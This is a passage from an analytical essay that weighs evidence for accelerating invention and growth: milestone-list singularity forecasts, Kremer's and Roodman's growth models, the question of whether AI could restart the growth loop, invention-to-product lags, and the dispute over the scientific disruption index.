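| Invention | 850 | 1712 | 1947 | 862, 235 | 0.27 | 2011 | 2035 |

In the top row, 1780 is when British productivity began to grow and 1970 is roughly when computing began to add noticeably to American growth. The middle row uses the peak of steam's contribution and the start of the American productivity surge. For gunpowder, both rows use the time when cannon began to decide sieges. All these dates are defensible, but depending on which are used, the next revolution could be nearly half a century away or 15 years in the past.

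None of the rows tests whether the ratio is constant, because three dates give only two gaps and so only one ratio. Panov's formula has three unknowns (t*, T and α), so it will fit any three dates exactly as long as the later gap is shorter.

Testing whether the intervals shrink at a constant rate requires at least a fourth date, and electricity can supply one. Adding the factory productivity surge that began in 1919 to the top row gives gaps of 360, 139 and 51 years, with nearly equal ratios of 0.39 and 0.37. But extending this series puts the next revolution in about 1989 and infinitely many more before about 2001, so two matching ratios were not enough for a good forecast. With dates of invention, adding Edison's lamp of 1879 gives ratios of 0.19 and 0.41, so on those dates the intervals do not shrink at a constant rate.

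### Whether the lists create the pattern

Longer lists give many more ratios, but someone has to choose the events. A historian in 2000 might pick three events from 10 to 100 years earlier, three from 100 to 1,000 years earlier, and three from 1,000 to 10,000 years earlier. The events would be about 30 years apart in the most recent period, 300 in the middle one and 3,000 in the oldest. The gaps would shrink this way even if important events had always happened at the same rate. The limit would fall near 2000 because the historian is counting back from that date.

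Modis's list looks very much like this. Sorting the 27 milestones that Kurzweil used by their distance from 2000 gives these counts:

| Years before 2000 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 4 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
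| 10 to 100 | 1 |
| Under 10 | 1 |

Most tenfold steps contain three or four milestones. The list has fewer in the last century, which probably explains why Korotayev's limit falls in 2029 rather than 2000.

The near-perfect R² is less impressive than it looks, because the intervals on the list range from 45 years to six billion, so even large errors barely lower it. For example, Modis's dates put 1.6 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while Korotayev's curve gives about 1.1 million.

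Schmidhuber raises this objection to his own list. He suggests that human memory and history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer further back in time. He imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. Because the gap had halved, this historian could have predicted that history would converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber also admits to a personal bias. He was born in 1963, very much wants to see the limit, and doesn't expect to live long past 2040.

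Modis has had similar doubts. In a 2012 book chapter, which he has since quoted, he asked whether there might be no acceleration at all. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

He answered in 2025 that the greatest milestones should still be remembered, however long ago they happened. He added that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent, from the Renaissance onwards, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything of that importance. This is a fairly convincing answer about forgetting, but people may still overrate recent events, which would also make the latest intervals too short.

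Modis tried to reduce the bias by combining several lists, but the combined list also has problems. One of its sources was a list of 25 milestones that ChatGPT generated and Modis checked and edited. That list probably reflects the emphasis of the histories in ChatGPT's training data. Modis also averaged the dates of events that cluster together, which put the First World War in a group of 19 events dated to 1896, 104 years before 2000.

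*How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (Korotayev, 2020) defends the pattern. Korotayev discusses the memory objection using the Weber–Fechner law, a psychological rule that people judge differences in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. Someone holding a heavy suitcase will not notice an extra book that would be obvious in an empty hand, and a century may likewise seem shorter the further back it lies. Korotayev accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but concludes that the pattern in the two lists comes mainly from a real acceleration.

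The agreement between Modis and Panov is one reason to believe him. Korotayev writes that he seriously doubted both lists, including their choice of events and their dates, until he found that such different lists gave nearly identical curves. But Modis and Panov both wrote in the early 2000s and had to cover billions of years with a few dozen events at most, so they could easily have spaced their choices in the same way without sharing a source.

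World population is better evidence, because it does not depend on which events a historian finds interesting. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population between 1 and 1958 CE had followed the same kind of hyperbola, with its limit on Friday, 13 November 2026. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but the acceleration is far too large to be an error of memory. Korotayev warns against reading much into how close the limits are, though, and attributes it largely to coincidence.

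The date is the weakest part of the argument, since it changes with the list. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* applies the same kind of hyperbola to technology alone over the past 40,000 years. The fit is again excellent (R² = 0.99), but the limit falls in the early twenty-second century. The American historian Henry Adams made two such calculations in 1909 and got 1921 and 2025. *Fresh Look at the Global History* (Harper 2020) reviews a collection of essays on the subject. One contributor to the collection arrives at the year 3930, and another, Graeme Snooks, argues that the trend is exponential and so has no limit.

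Some of the acceleration is very likely real. The way people live has changed more since 1800 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age, and that difference doesn't depend on which milestones are chosen. But the lists don't show how much of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of events, and they give no reliable date for the next revolution.

### A limit or a turning point

Korotayev takes the limits of 2027 and 2029 as a sign that the long acceleration is ending, and thinks that the slowdown has probably already begun. He does not expect the rate of change to become infinite, or even to rise steeply, as those dates approach. He points to population growth, which began to fall below von Foerster's hyperbola in the early 1970s, half a century before the curve's limit, as families in much of the world had fewer children. Writing in 2018, he saw no reason to expect population growth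 to jump by von Foerster's Friday.

Modis also expects a slowdown, and according to Harper he has called forecasting a singularity "pure speculation". His own data can hardly settle the matter, because the early part of a bell-shaped curve looks exponential. Modis found that both his curves described the milestones about equally well except for the most recent point, so the choice between forecasting longer intervals and forecasting endless acceleration depends mainly on that one date.

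More recently, Korotayev has drawn a very different conclusion from the same limits. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 "close to one", because those dates coincide with the singularity in the milestone series. They expect a 15- to 20-year period in which human evolution could branch.

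The two positions agree that the old pattern will end at about this time. But Akaev and colleagues need the limit to be evidence about AI in particular, and a list of fossils, empires and inventions doesn't show how close researchers are to building human-level AI. It may well arrive by 2029, but the evidence for that has to come from AI research. Panov's original limit, calculated from nearly the same events, passed in 2004, and nothing comparable happened then.

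## Why invention might speed itself up

A list of milestones doesn't show why the intervals between them should keep shrinking. The forecasts would be more convincing if each advance made the next one come sooner, and researchers have proposed two ways this could happen. First, inventors build new technologies from old ones, so each invention may give later inventors more to build with. Second, better technology may support more people, who then have more ideas.

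### Building new technologies from old ones

The aeroplane combined two existing technologies, the glider and the internal combustion engine. If any two technologies might combine like this, n technologies form n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. Ten technologies give 45 pairs and twenty give 190, so doubling the number of technologies roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, wrote this as an equation for the number of inventions, N:

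dN/dt = μN¹⁺ᶻ

The left side is the number of new inventions per year, and μ is a constant. If z is 0, inventions grow exponentially. If z is 1, as it would be if inventors could pair any invention with any other, the number of new inventions per year rises with the square of N. The result is hyperbolic growth, with its limit at a date tₛ:

N = 1 / [μ(tₛ − t)]

Fitting the equation to American patents gave a z of about 1.14 and a limit in 2027. But the fit covers only the recent part of a record that runs from 1835 to 2010. Patents grew roughly exponentially during the industrial revolution, then slower than exponentially until the 1990s. Solé and colleagues admit that choosing which years to use is hard, partly because changes at the patent office also affect the count.

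Their results on ageing are more useful than the date. Inventors rarely build on very old technologies, so the stock of useful parts is smaller than the total number of inventions. In one version of the model, an invention's usefulness declines slowly as newer ones appear and never quite disappears. Growth then explodes only if

k > 1/(1 − γ)

where k is the number of inventions that go into each new one and γ measures how fast they age. For pairs, γ must be below 0.5.

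In the other version, usefulness declines exponentially, so very old inventions become almost worthless. The usable stock then levels off, at about half a million inventions in the worked example. Growth looks hyperbolic at first but eventually settles at a constant number of new inventions per year. Early data could therefore look much the same whether the rate of invention would keep growing hyperbolically or level off.

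*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses recombination to explain the Industrial Revolution. In the model, people can modify one good or combine up to four, and each attempt has a small fixed chance of producing something worth making. Doubling the number of goods from 50 to 100 increases the possible combinations of four seventeenfold, from about 230,000 to 3.9 million. The variety of goods in the model therefore grows very slowly for thousands of years and then grows rapidly.

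They conclude that a takeoff was certain to happen eventually, and that its start in England was largely an accident. Bad rulers could only delay the takeoff. They retell a Roman story in which a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed to protect the price of gold. In the model, such behaviour lowers the chance that a combination succeeds, but any chance above zero eventually leads to a takeoff.

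The model's good match with history is weak evidence for it, because Koppl and colleagues chose its settings to reproduce world output since 1 CE and took population from historical estimates. A takeoff that is certain to come eventually could have come in 1200, or not until 2400.

Both models also leave out the cost of testing the combinations. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in the late 1990s that this cost eventually becomes the limit. A thousand technologies allow 499,500 pairs, and a laboratory that tests a thousand pairs a year would need about five centuries to try them all. Two thousand technologies allow nearly two million pairs, but the laboratory still tests only a thousand a year. Once there are more promising combinations than anyone can test, adding more makes little difference. Progress then depends on how many people and how much money a society has for research.

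### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains how better technology could increase the number of inventors. He starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until it reaches the most people the available technology can feed.

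In symbols, p is the population, g is research productivity per person, and α is the percentage by which output rises when the workforce grows by 1%:

growth rate of technology = gp

growth rate of population = gp/(1 − α)

More ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Since the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

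Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back to one million BCE. In 10,000 BCE the population was about 4 million and growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1 CE it was 170 million and growing by 0.06%, and in 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2%. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

His other test compares places that lost contact with each other. When the ice melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions. If larger populations invent more, the largest regions should have had the best technology when Europeans reconnected them around 1500.

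| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

Kremer finds that the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, a match that had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by accident. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

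This is better evidence than the long population series, in which any two things that both increased over time would appear related. But there are only five regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's simplest equation also predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure.

The loop did not last. In Kremer's fuller model, people can have children only so fast. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise, and richer families tend to have fewer children. In much of western Europe, birth rates began a lasting decline around 1880. The decline came later elsewhere, and world population growth peaked only in the 1960s. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s.

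New ideas still raised output after that, but higher output no longer led to faster population growth. By 2020 population was growing by about 1% a year, half its peak rate.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) treats history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted two versions of this model to estimates of world output over two million years. The table gives the doubling times from his May 2000 revision.

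| Mode | Three-mode fit | Four-mode fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode (extrapolated) | 1.3–2.3 weeks | 18 days to 4 years |

Hanson prefers the three-mode fit, in which output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to about two weeks. He calls this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on the choice of fit. The four-mode fit matches the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, and it allows a doubling time as long as four years.

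The 6.3-year doubling time is itself an extrapolation. It would require growth of more than 11% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson attributes this to a very gradual change from farming to industry, in which the industrial mode overtakes the older one only in 2020. But world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, so it was not approaching a six-year doubling time.

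Hanson also checked what the two fits would have predicted in 1900 for growth over the following century. The four-mode fit gave 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred fit gave only 22-fold.

He estimated the date of the next transition by assuming that the industrial mode would last about as many doublings as an earlier one. He got ten dates by varying the fit, the earlier mode and the way of counting. Three, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote. The others range from 2032 to 2162.

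In the May 2000 version, Hanson concludes that the economy will probably change dramatically in the next hundred years. In the more cautious October 2000 revision, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within a century, although he now measures its doubling time in days. In a 2008 article quoted by Econlib (2008), he expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold, from a doubling time of about 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 and 250 gives three months and three weeks. His range requires a starting doubling time of about six years, as in the older fit.

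Hanson suggests that an economy may need to reach a certain size or density before a faster way of growing becomes possible. That way of growing could exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth. His example for industry is networks of scientific specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. This reasonably explains how a jump in the growth rate might happen, but it gives no reason to expect the next jump to be as large as the last two.

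### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to Kremer's loop with better statistics. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data. Roodman added random shocks, such as epidemics, whose effects carry forward into later growth. In simplified form, his equation for world output, y, is:

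growth rate = s·yᴮ + δ + random shock

Here s and δ are constants, and δ covers things like depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average, and if it is above 0, growth tends to accelerate as the economy gets larger. Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving aside δ and the shocks, each doubling of the economy would then raise its growth rate by almost half.

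In the fitted model, output goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047. The model gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, which would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could accelerate sharply or collapse. He posted the paper on a preprint server in May 2026 with the 2020 estimates unchanged.

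He also simulated the loop with several inputs, including technology, capital and population. Two runs started with almost identical values, 0.03117 and 0.03107, for everything except population. The first took off around 1800, and the second fell into permanent poverty. A loop of this kind therefore doesn't guarantee a takeoff, contrary to what Koppl and colleagues concluded from recombination.

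Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient data cannot support any of this. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson replaced some of the oldest figures with estimates from genetic evidence, but What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls that method too unreliable or too patchy for this purpose.

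When Garfinkel tested only Kremer's data up to 1700, he could not rule out exponential growth. His estimate of the exponent that Roodman calls B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for exponential growth. He thinks it is at least as likely that growth changed once, over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons that had little to do with population size.

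In the discussion of his post, Garfinkel summarises one possible explanation from the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, so machines that saved labour were worth inventing, and England had cheap coal to run them. Potatoes and maize from the Americas, which fed a larger population in the same period, may also have contributed. If a lucky combination like this caused the acceleration, we can infer little from it about whether another is coming. With only two big transitions to study, farming and industry, it is hard to tell whether they reflect a general law or a coincidence.

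Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied with a calculation showing how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same growth rate would have multiplied it by 13,000 in the ten thousand years before. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is plausible without any acceleration. The estimate for 1 CE could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

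Christiano accepted that these centuries provide little evidence. He still prefers steady acceleration with random shocks, because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate modes and fits the data since 1500, which are better. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few centuries would produce much the same data. Even recent figures are rough. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

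Roodman conceded more than Christiano did. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was surprisingly high, which suggests a jump. He now finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes are in the past. But he objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, even though any value above 0 leads to an explosion. He adds that a history of jumps isn't necessarily reassuring, since Hanson extrapolated from one and got a doubling time of weeks.

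Garfinkel seems right about the data. The 10⁻⁶⁹ shows that an equation can give a near-certain result even when it may be the wrong equation, and the 2047 date deserves little weight. His criticism is less of a problem for the idea behind the loop, because an invention can serve any number of people without having to be invented again. Whether growth could accelerate again depends mainly on whether anything can replace the link that falling birth rates broke.

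### Whether AI could restore the loop

AI might replace that link. If machines could do research, a richer society could add researchers by building more computers, whatever its birth rate. The loop could also run much faster. A child takes more than two decades to become a researcher, but anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI system almost immediately.

Tom Davidson made this case in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He found no good reason in economics to dismiss it, though many forecasters would simply extend the present growth of about 3% a year. Holden Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that in most standard growth models, growth becomes explosive if machines take over all research and all production. He thinks that automating research alone would probably be enough, and that growth would start to accelerate before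 full automation if the pace of automation increased.

Roodman shows that growth can accelerate even if new ideas are getting harder to find, provided that output feeds back into every input, including research. In his model, an exponent measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further advances, and a negative value means that each advance makes the next one harder. American data for 1930–2015 suggest a value of about −3, but with his illustrative numbers, it would have to fall below −9 before a standstill could be stable.

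Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect an explosion than people might otherwise suppose, which weakens the case without refuting it. Karnofsky agrees that the argument would be somewhat weaker if history turned out to be a series of jumps, but notes that the theory would still stand. That is fair, but the theory would then have no clear past example of the loop.

A more serious problem is that the strongest results assume machines can do everything. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, that part can hold back the rest. Weitzman's limit applies to AI researchers too, since they can propose far more combinations than laboratories can test. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this limit applies in fields where experiments are slow or expensive. The loop also needs energy and raw materials, and Roodman warns that growth could exhaust a resource it depends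 on.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument concerns a different link, the one from ideas to output. If firms take decades to put AI to use, the extra income that would pay for more machine researchers also arrives slowly. This is a strong reply for the economy as a whole, but a weaker one for AI companies, which can spend their revenue and their investors' money on computers long before most other firms have changed how they work.

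Even if the loop works, it might not produce a sudden jump. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten. Growth that fast would be unprecedented in the world economy, but it would show up in the statistics while most of the economy was still running as before.

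## Whether invention has in fact been getting faster

If each advance makes the next one come sooner, invention should be measurably speeding up. Researchers have measured how long inventions take to appear and to become products, counted breakthrough patents, and estimated how fast individual technologies improve. The results conflict, partly because these measures cover different things and partly because several have serious flaws.

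### How long inventions wait

In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, studied how long major inventions took to appear after they became possible. He had an AI model estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible and when making it would have been "straightforward". About 90% appeared within 50 years of the second date. Of those that appeared after 1900, 75% appeared within 10 years of it.

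The aeroplane, for example, became possible only with a light engine. Engineers developed light petrol engines in the 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

If most inventions come soon after they become possible, quicker inventors can bring them forward by only a few years. The speed of invention then depends mainly on how fast better materials, more precise tools, cheaper energy and other prerequisites arrive.

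The need for prerequisites limits compression less than it might seem, because many prerequisites are themselves inventions. Suppose five inventions each depend on the one before, and each appears ten years after it becomes possible. The chain takes 50 years, but it would take five if researchers cut every wait to one year. Research alone cannot supply some prerequisites, however, such as the power stations and wiring that Edison's lamp needed.

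Potter's dates are also judgements in hindsight. An AI model trained on accounts of which engine the Wright brothers needed and when they flew may put the straightforward date too close to 1903. The list includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it leaves out anything that has been possible for a century but that nobody has thought of. It also ends in 1970, so it gives no evidence about whether waits have changed since.

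### From invention to product

Older studies measured the next stage, from an invention to a product on the market. In a 1962 study of the oil refining industry, the economist John Enos compared 46 inventions from refining and other industries. The lag averaged 11 years in refining and about 14 elsewhere, but it varied widely, from one year for Freon refrigerants to 79 for the fluorescent lamp.

Frank Lynn's 1966 study for an American government commission on automation examined 20 major innovations. It found that the average time from discovery to product fell from 37 years in 1885–1919 to 24 years in 1920–1944 and 14 years in 1945–1964.

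These figures are weaker evidence of acceleration than they look, because an average can fall like this even when nothing has sped up. Suppose inventors made five inventions in 1900, five in 1925 and five in 1945, and the inventions in each group took 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 years to become products. A researcher working in 1965 could measure only the lags that had ended by then.

| Year of invention | Lags that had ended by 1965 | Average lag | On the market within 20 years |
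|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 25 years | 2 of 5 |
| 1925 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 years | 2 of 5 |
| 1945 | 5, 15 | 10 years | 2 of 5 |

The average falls from 25 years to 10 because it leaves out the slow inventions of 1925 and 1945. The last column avoids this problem by using the same 20-year period for every group. But that requires a list that includes unused inventions, and in 1965 hardly anyone could have said which of those would matter.

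Lynn's study is open to the same bias, since a discovery made in 1950 could appear in it only if it had become a product by 1966. Companies built large research laboratories in this period and became better at developing products, so some of the decline was probably real, but the averages don't show how much.

### Weapons that take longer to develop

Weapons, by contrast, have been taking longer to develop. *Slowing Military Change* (Alach, 2008) compares two American fighters, the P-51 Mustang of the Second World War and the F-22 Raptor. The P-51 began with a British visit to the manufacturer in April 1940. The company built a prototype without an engine in 117 days, and the aircraft was flying reconnaissance missions two years after the visit. The US Air Force set the first requirements for the F-22 in 1981, and it became operational in December 2005, 24 years later.

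Two aircraft could easily be a misleading pair, so Alach also traces the fighters in between.

| Fighter | First concept or requirements | In service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-26 | 1931 | 1933 | 2 |
| P-40 | 1937 | 1940 | 3 |
| P-51 | 1940 | 1942 | 2 |
| F-86 | 1944 | 1949 | 5 |
| F-4 | 1953 | 1961 | 8 |
| F-15 | 1965 | 1975 | 10 |
| F-16 | 1972 | 1979 | 7 |
| F/A-18 | 1972 | 1982 | 10 |
| F-22 | 1981 | 2005 | 24 |

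Fighters' basic performance improved a great deal at first, but the gains shrank in later aircraft. Top speed rose fourfold between the P-40 and the F-4, from 609 to 2,415 km/h. The F-15 was only 25% faster than the F-4, and the F-16 and F/A-18 were slower than the F-15.

Alach expects readers to object that the P-51 was a rushed wartime project and a much simpler machine. He replies that these differences explain the F-22's delay but do not make it less real. That is fair, but the reasons matter for judging whether development can be compressed, because governments can restore wartime urgency more easily than they can make a stealth fighter simple. Most of the F-22's delay also came after the invention stage. A prototype flew in 1990, and turning it into an aircraft that squadrons could use took another 15 years. The Soviet Union, which the F-22 was meant to fight, collapsed during that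 time.

Speed is also a poor measure of what the F-22 added. It was hard to detect by radar, and its main computer had about 5,000 times as much memory as the F-15's. Alach accepts electronics as a partial exception, but notes that the armed forces were following the commercial market. An ordinary desktop computer in 2005 had more memory than the F-22.

Soviet tanks give a more mixed result. The time from prototype to service was three years for the T-54 in 1949 and five for the T-90 in 1993, with no steady trend in between. But new models came less often. The gap between prototypes grew from five years (T-64 to T-72) to nine (T-72 to T-80) and then twelve (T-80 to T-90).

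The latest American figures suggest that weapons development is still slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Defense Department's costliest programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time from the start of a major programme to a first usable capability at just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that have reached this point took 11 years on average, and 17 that haven't are expected to take nearly 12.5.

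Even these averages probably understate development times, because they leave out the most troubled programmes. Six programmes, most of them long delayed, have no new delivery date yet, and cancelled programmes never get a completion time. By late 2025, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion, and the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO expects the 12-year average to rise.

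Weapons are an extreme case, with unusually demanding requirements and only one main customer. But they show that development can slow down during decades of rapid progress in the underlying technology, since all the parts have to work together and pass their tests.

### Counting breakthrough patents

A broader measure would count important inventions in every field. Patents are hard to use for this because most describe minor improvements, and the number of later patents that cite them is an unreliable guide to their importance. William Burroughs's 1888 patent for a calculating machine, a forerunner of the computer, had three recorded citations by 2018. A 2002 patent for a way of swinging on a swing, granted to a five-year-old, had eleven, some of them from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

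Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used the wording of patents instead. They compared the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010, giving most weight to terms that were rare when the earlier patent of each pair appeared. They then calculated:

importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years / similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

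Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor scores well on this measure. It was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of later patents repeated. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system also resembles the patents that followed it, but it resembles earlier ones too, so it doesn't count as a breakthrough.

After adjusting for the average score in each year, Kelly and colleagues counted the top 10% of all patents as breakthroughs and divided the yearly number by the American population. They found three waves:

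- 1870–1880, with the telephone, electric lighting and better railways;
- 1920–1935, mainly in chemicals and plastics;
- 1985 to the end of the data in 2010, in computing, genetics and telecommunications.

The waves began 50 and then 65 years apart, so on this evidence the intervals between them have not been shrinking.

The method seems to pick out important inventions fairly well. Kelly and colleagues tested it on about 250 famous patents, which on average scored higher than 74% of all patents, compared with only 54% when ranked by citations. But it missed some badly, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

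The index is less reliable for comparing the size of the waves. Taking out each year's average removes changes in language, but it would also remove any general rise or fall in patent quality. The count of breakthroughs then depends partly on how many patents inventors file, and filings per person rose sharply after 1980. Kelly and colleagues warn that software patents in particular may look influential only because many similar ones followed.

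When the index was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, productivity grew by an extra 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year over the next decade. This supports the idea that inventions come in waves, but not that each wave is faster than the last.

### The dispute over disruptive science

The best-known evidence of a slowdown comes from citations. Park, Leahey and Funk analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), and argued that new work had become less likely to make older work obsolete.

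Their measure, the CD index, looks at what later papers cite. If a discovery replaces what came before, later researchers should cite it and ignore the older work it drew on. If it only adds to existing knowledge, they should cite both. The score is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that within five years, 30 papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite it along with its references and 60 cite only the references. The score is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2.

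Average scores fell in every broad field. An earlier draft of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), reports that the fall was steepest at the beginning and that scores for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005. However, Science Media Centre Spain (2023) reports that only the share of disruptive work fell, while the absolute number stayed about constant. On that reading, breakthroughs kept coming at about the same rate but made up a smaller part of a much larger literature, which fits other evidence that each advance now takes more researchers.

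The main objection is that missing data can inflate scores. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score. The main analysis included them, but a bug in the plotting software left them out of the published charts of the score distribution.

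Holst and colleagues then looked up the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents listed with no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some. Such errors were more common in older records, so early work looked more disruptive than it was. When they excluded the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

Park and his co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics' own data were bad. Much of the critique relied on SciSciNet, a free database, because the one behind the original study is not openly available. SciSciNet listed about three times as many works without references as the original database did. Many of these were not research, including obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled,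 48 were also in the original database, which had references for 45 of them. The original study had excluded the other three.

Park and colleagues also ran the critics' statistical model on the original data, with a separate adjustment for works without references. The average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That drop is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize. The score for patents fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010.

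*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then the critique had a milder title, which said only that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, quotes one of them as saying that their result does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either.

The reply is convincing about the children's books, and some decline probably remains after correcting the references. But scores would fall over time even if every record were perfect, because researchers now publish more and cite more, which makes later papers more likely to cite something on any given reference list. If R in the example above rose from 60 to 160, the score would halve to 0.1, though the discovery would be no less important. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) makes this objection. According to The Economist's *Maybe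 scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, its lead author, Alexander Petersen, and his colleagues later concluded that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

Patents may follow a different trend from papers. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) corrected for citations missing from the original data and found that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, especially in information technology.

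The original authors and two colleagues have since collected 105 studies of the question in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and they report that the large majority found a decline. Some of these studies don't use citations. One analyzed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others measured how closely new cars and mobile phones resembled earlier models.

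The number of studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many use the same index on overlapping databases. Studies that don't use citations can also be biased towards a decline. For example, the first phones in a database have few or no earlier phones to resemble, so they tend to look original. One study also found falling disruptiveness in Japanese woodblock prints, which may reflect the method more than any change in the art.

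The exceptions include AI. One study in the inventory found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents had become less so over two decades. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. At the least, it is a poor measure of speed, because computer chips improved enormously through decades of work that built on earlier chips, and the index would count much of that work as consolidation.

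### Sudden jumps and steady improvement

Another way to look for acceleration is to measure performance directly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported in 2020 on a search for sudden jumps in 37 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record height had been rising by one metre a year, a building 100 metres taller than the last record would be a jump of about 100 years.

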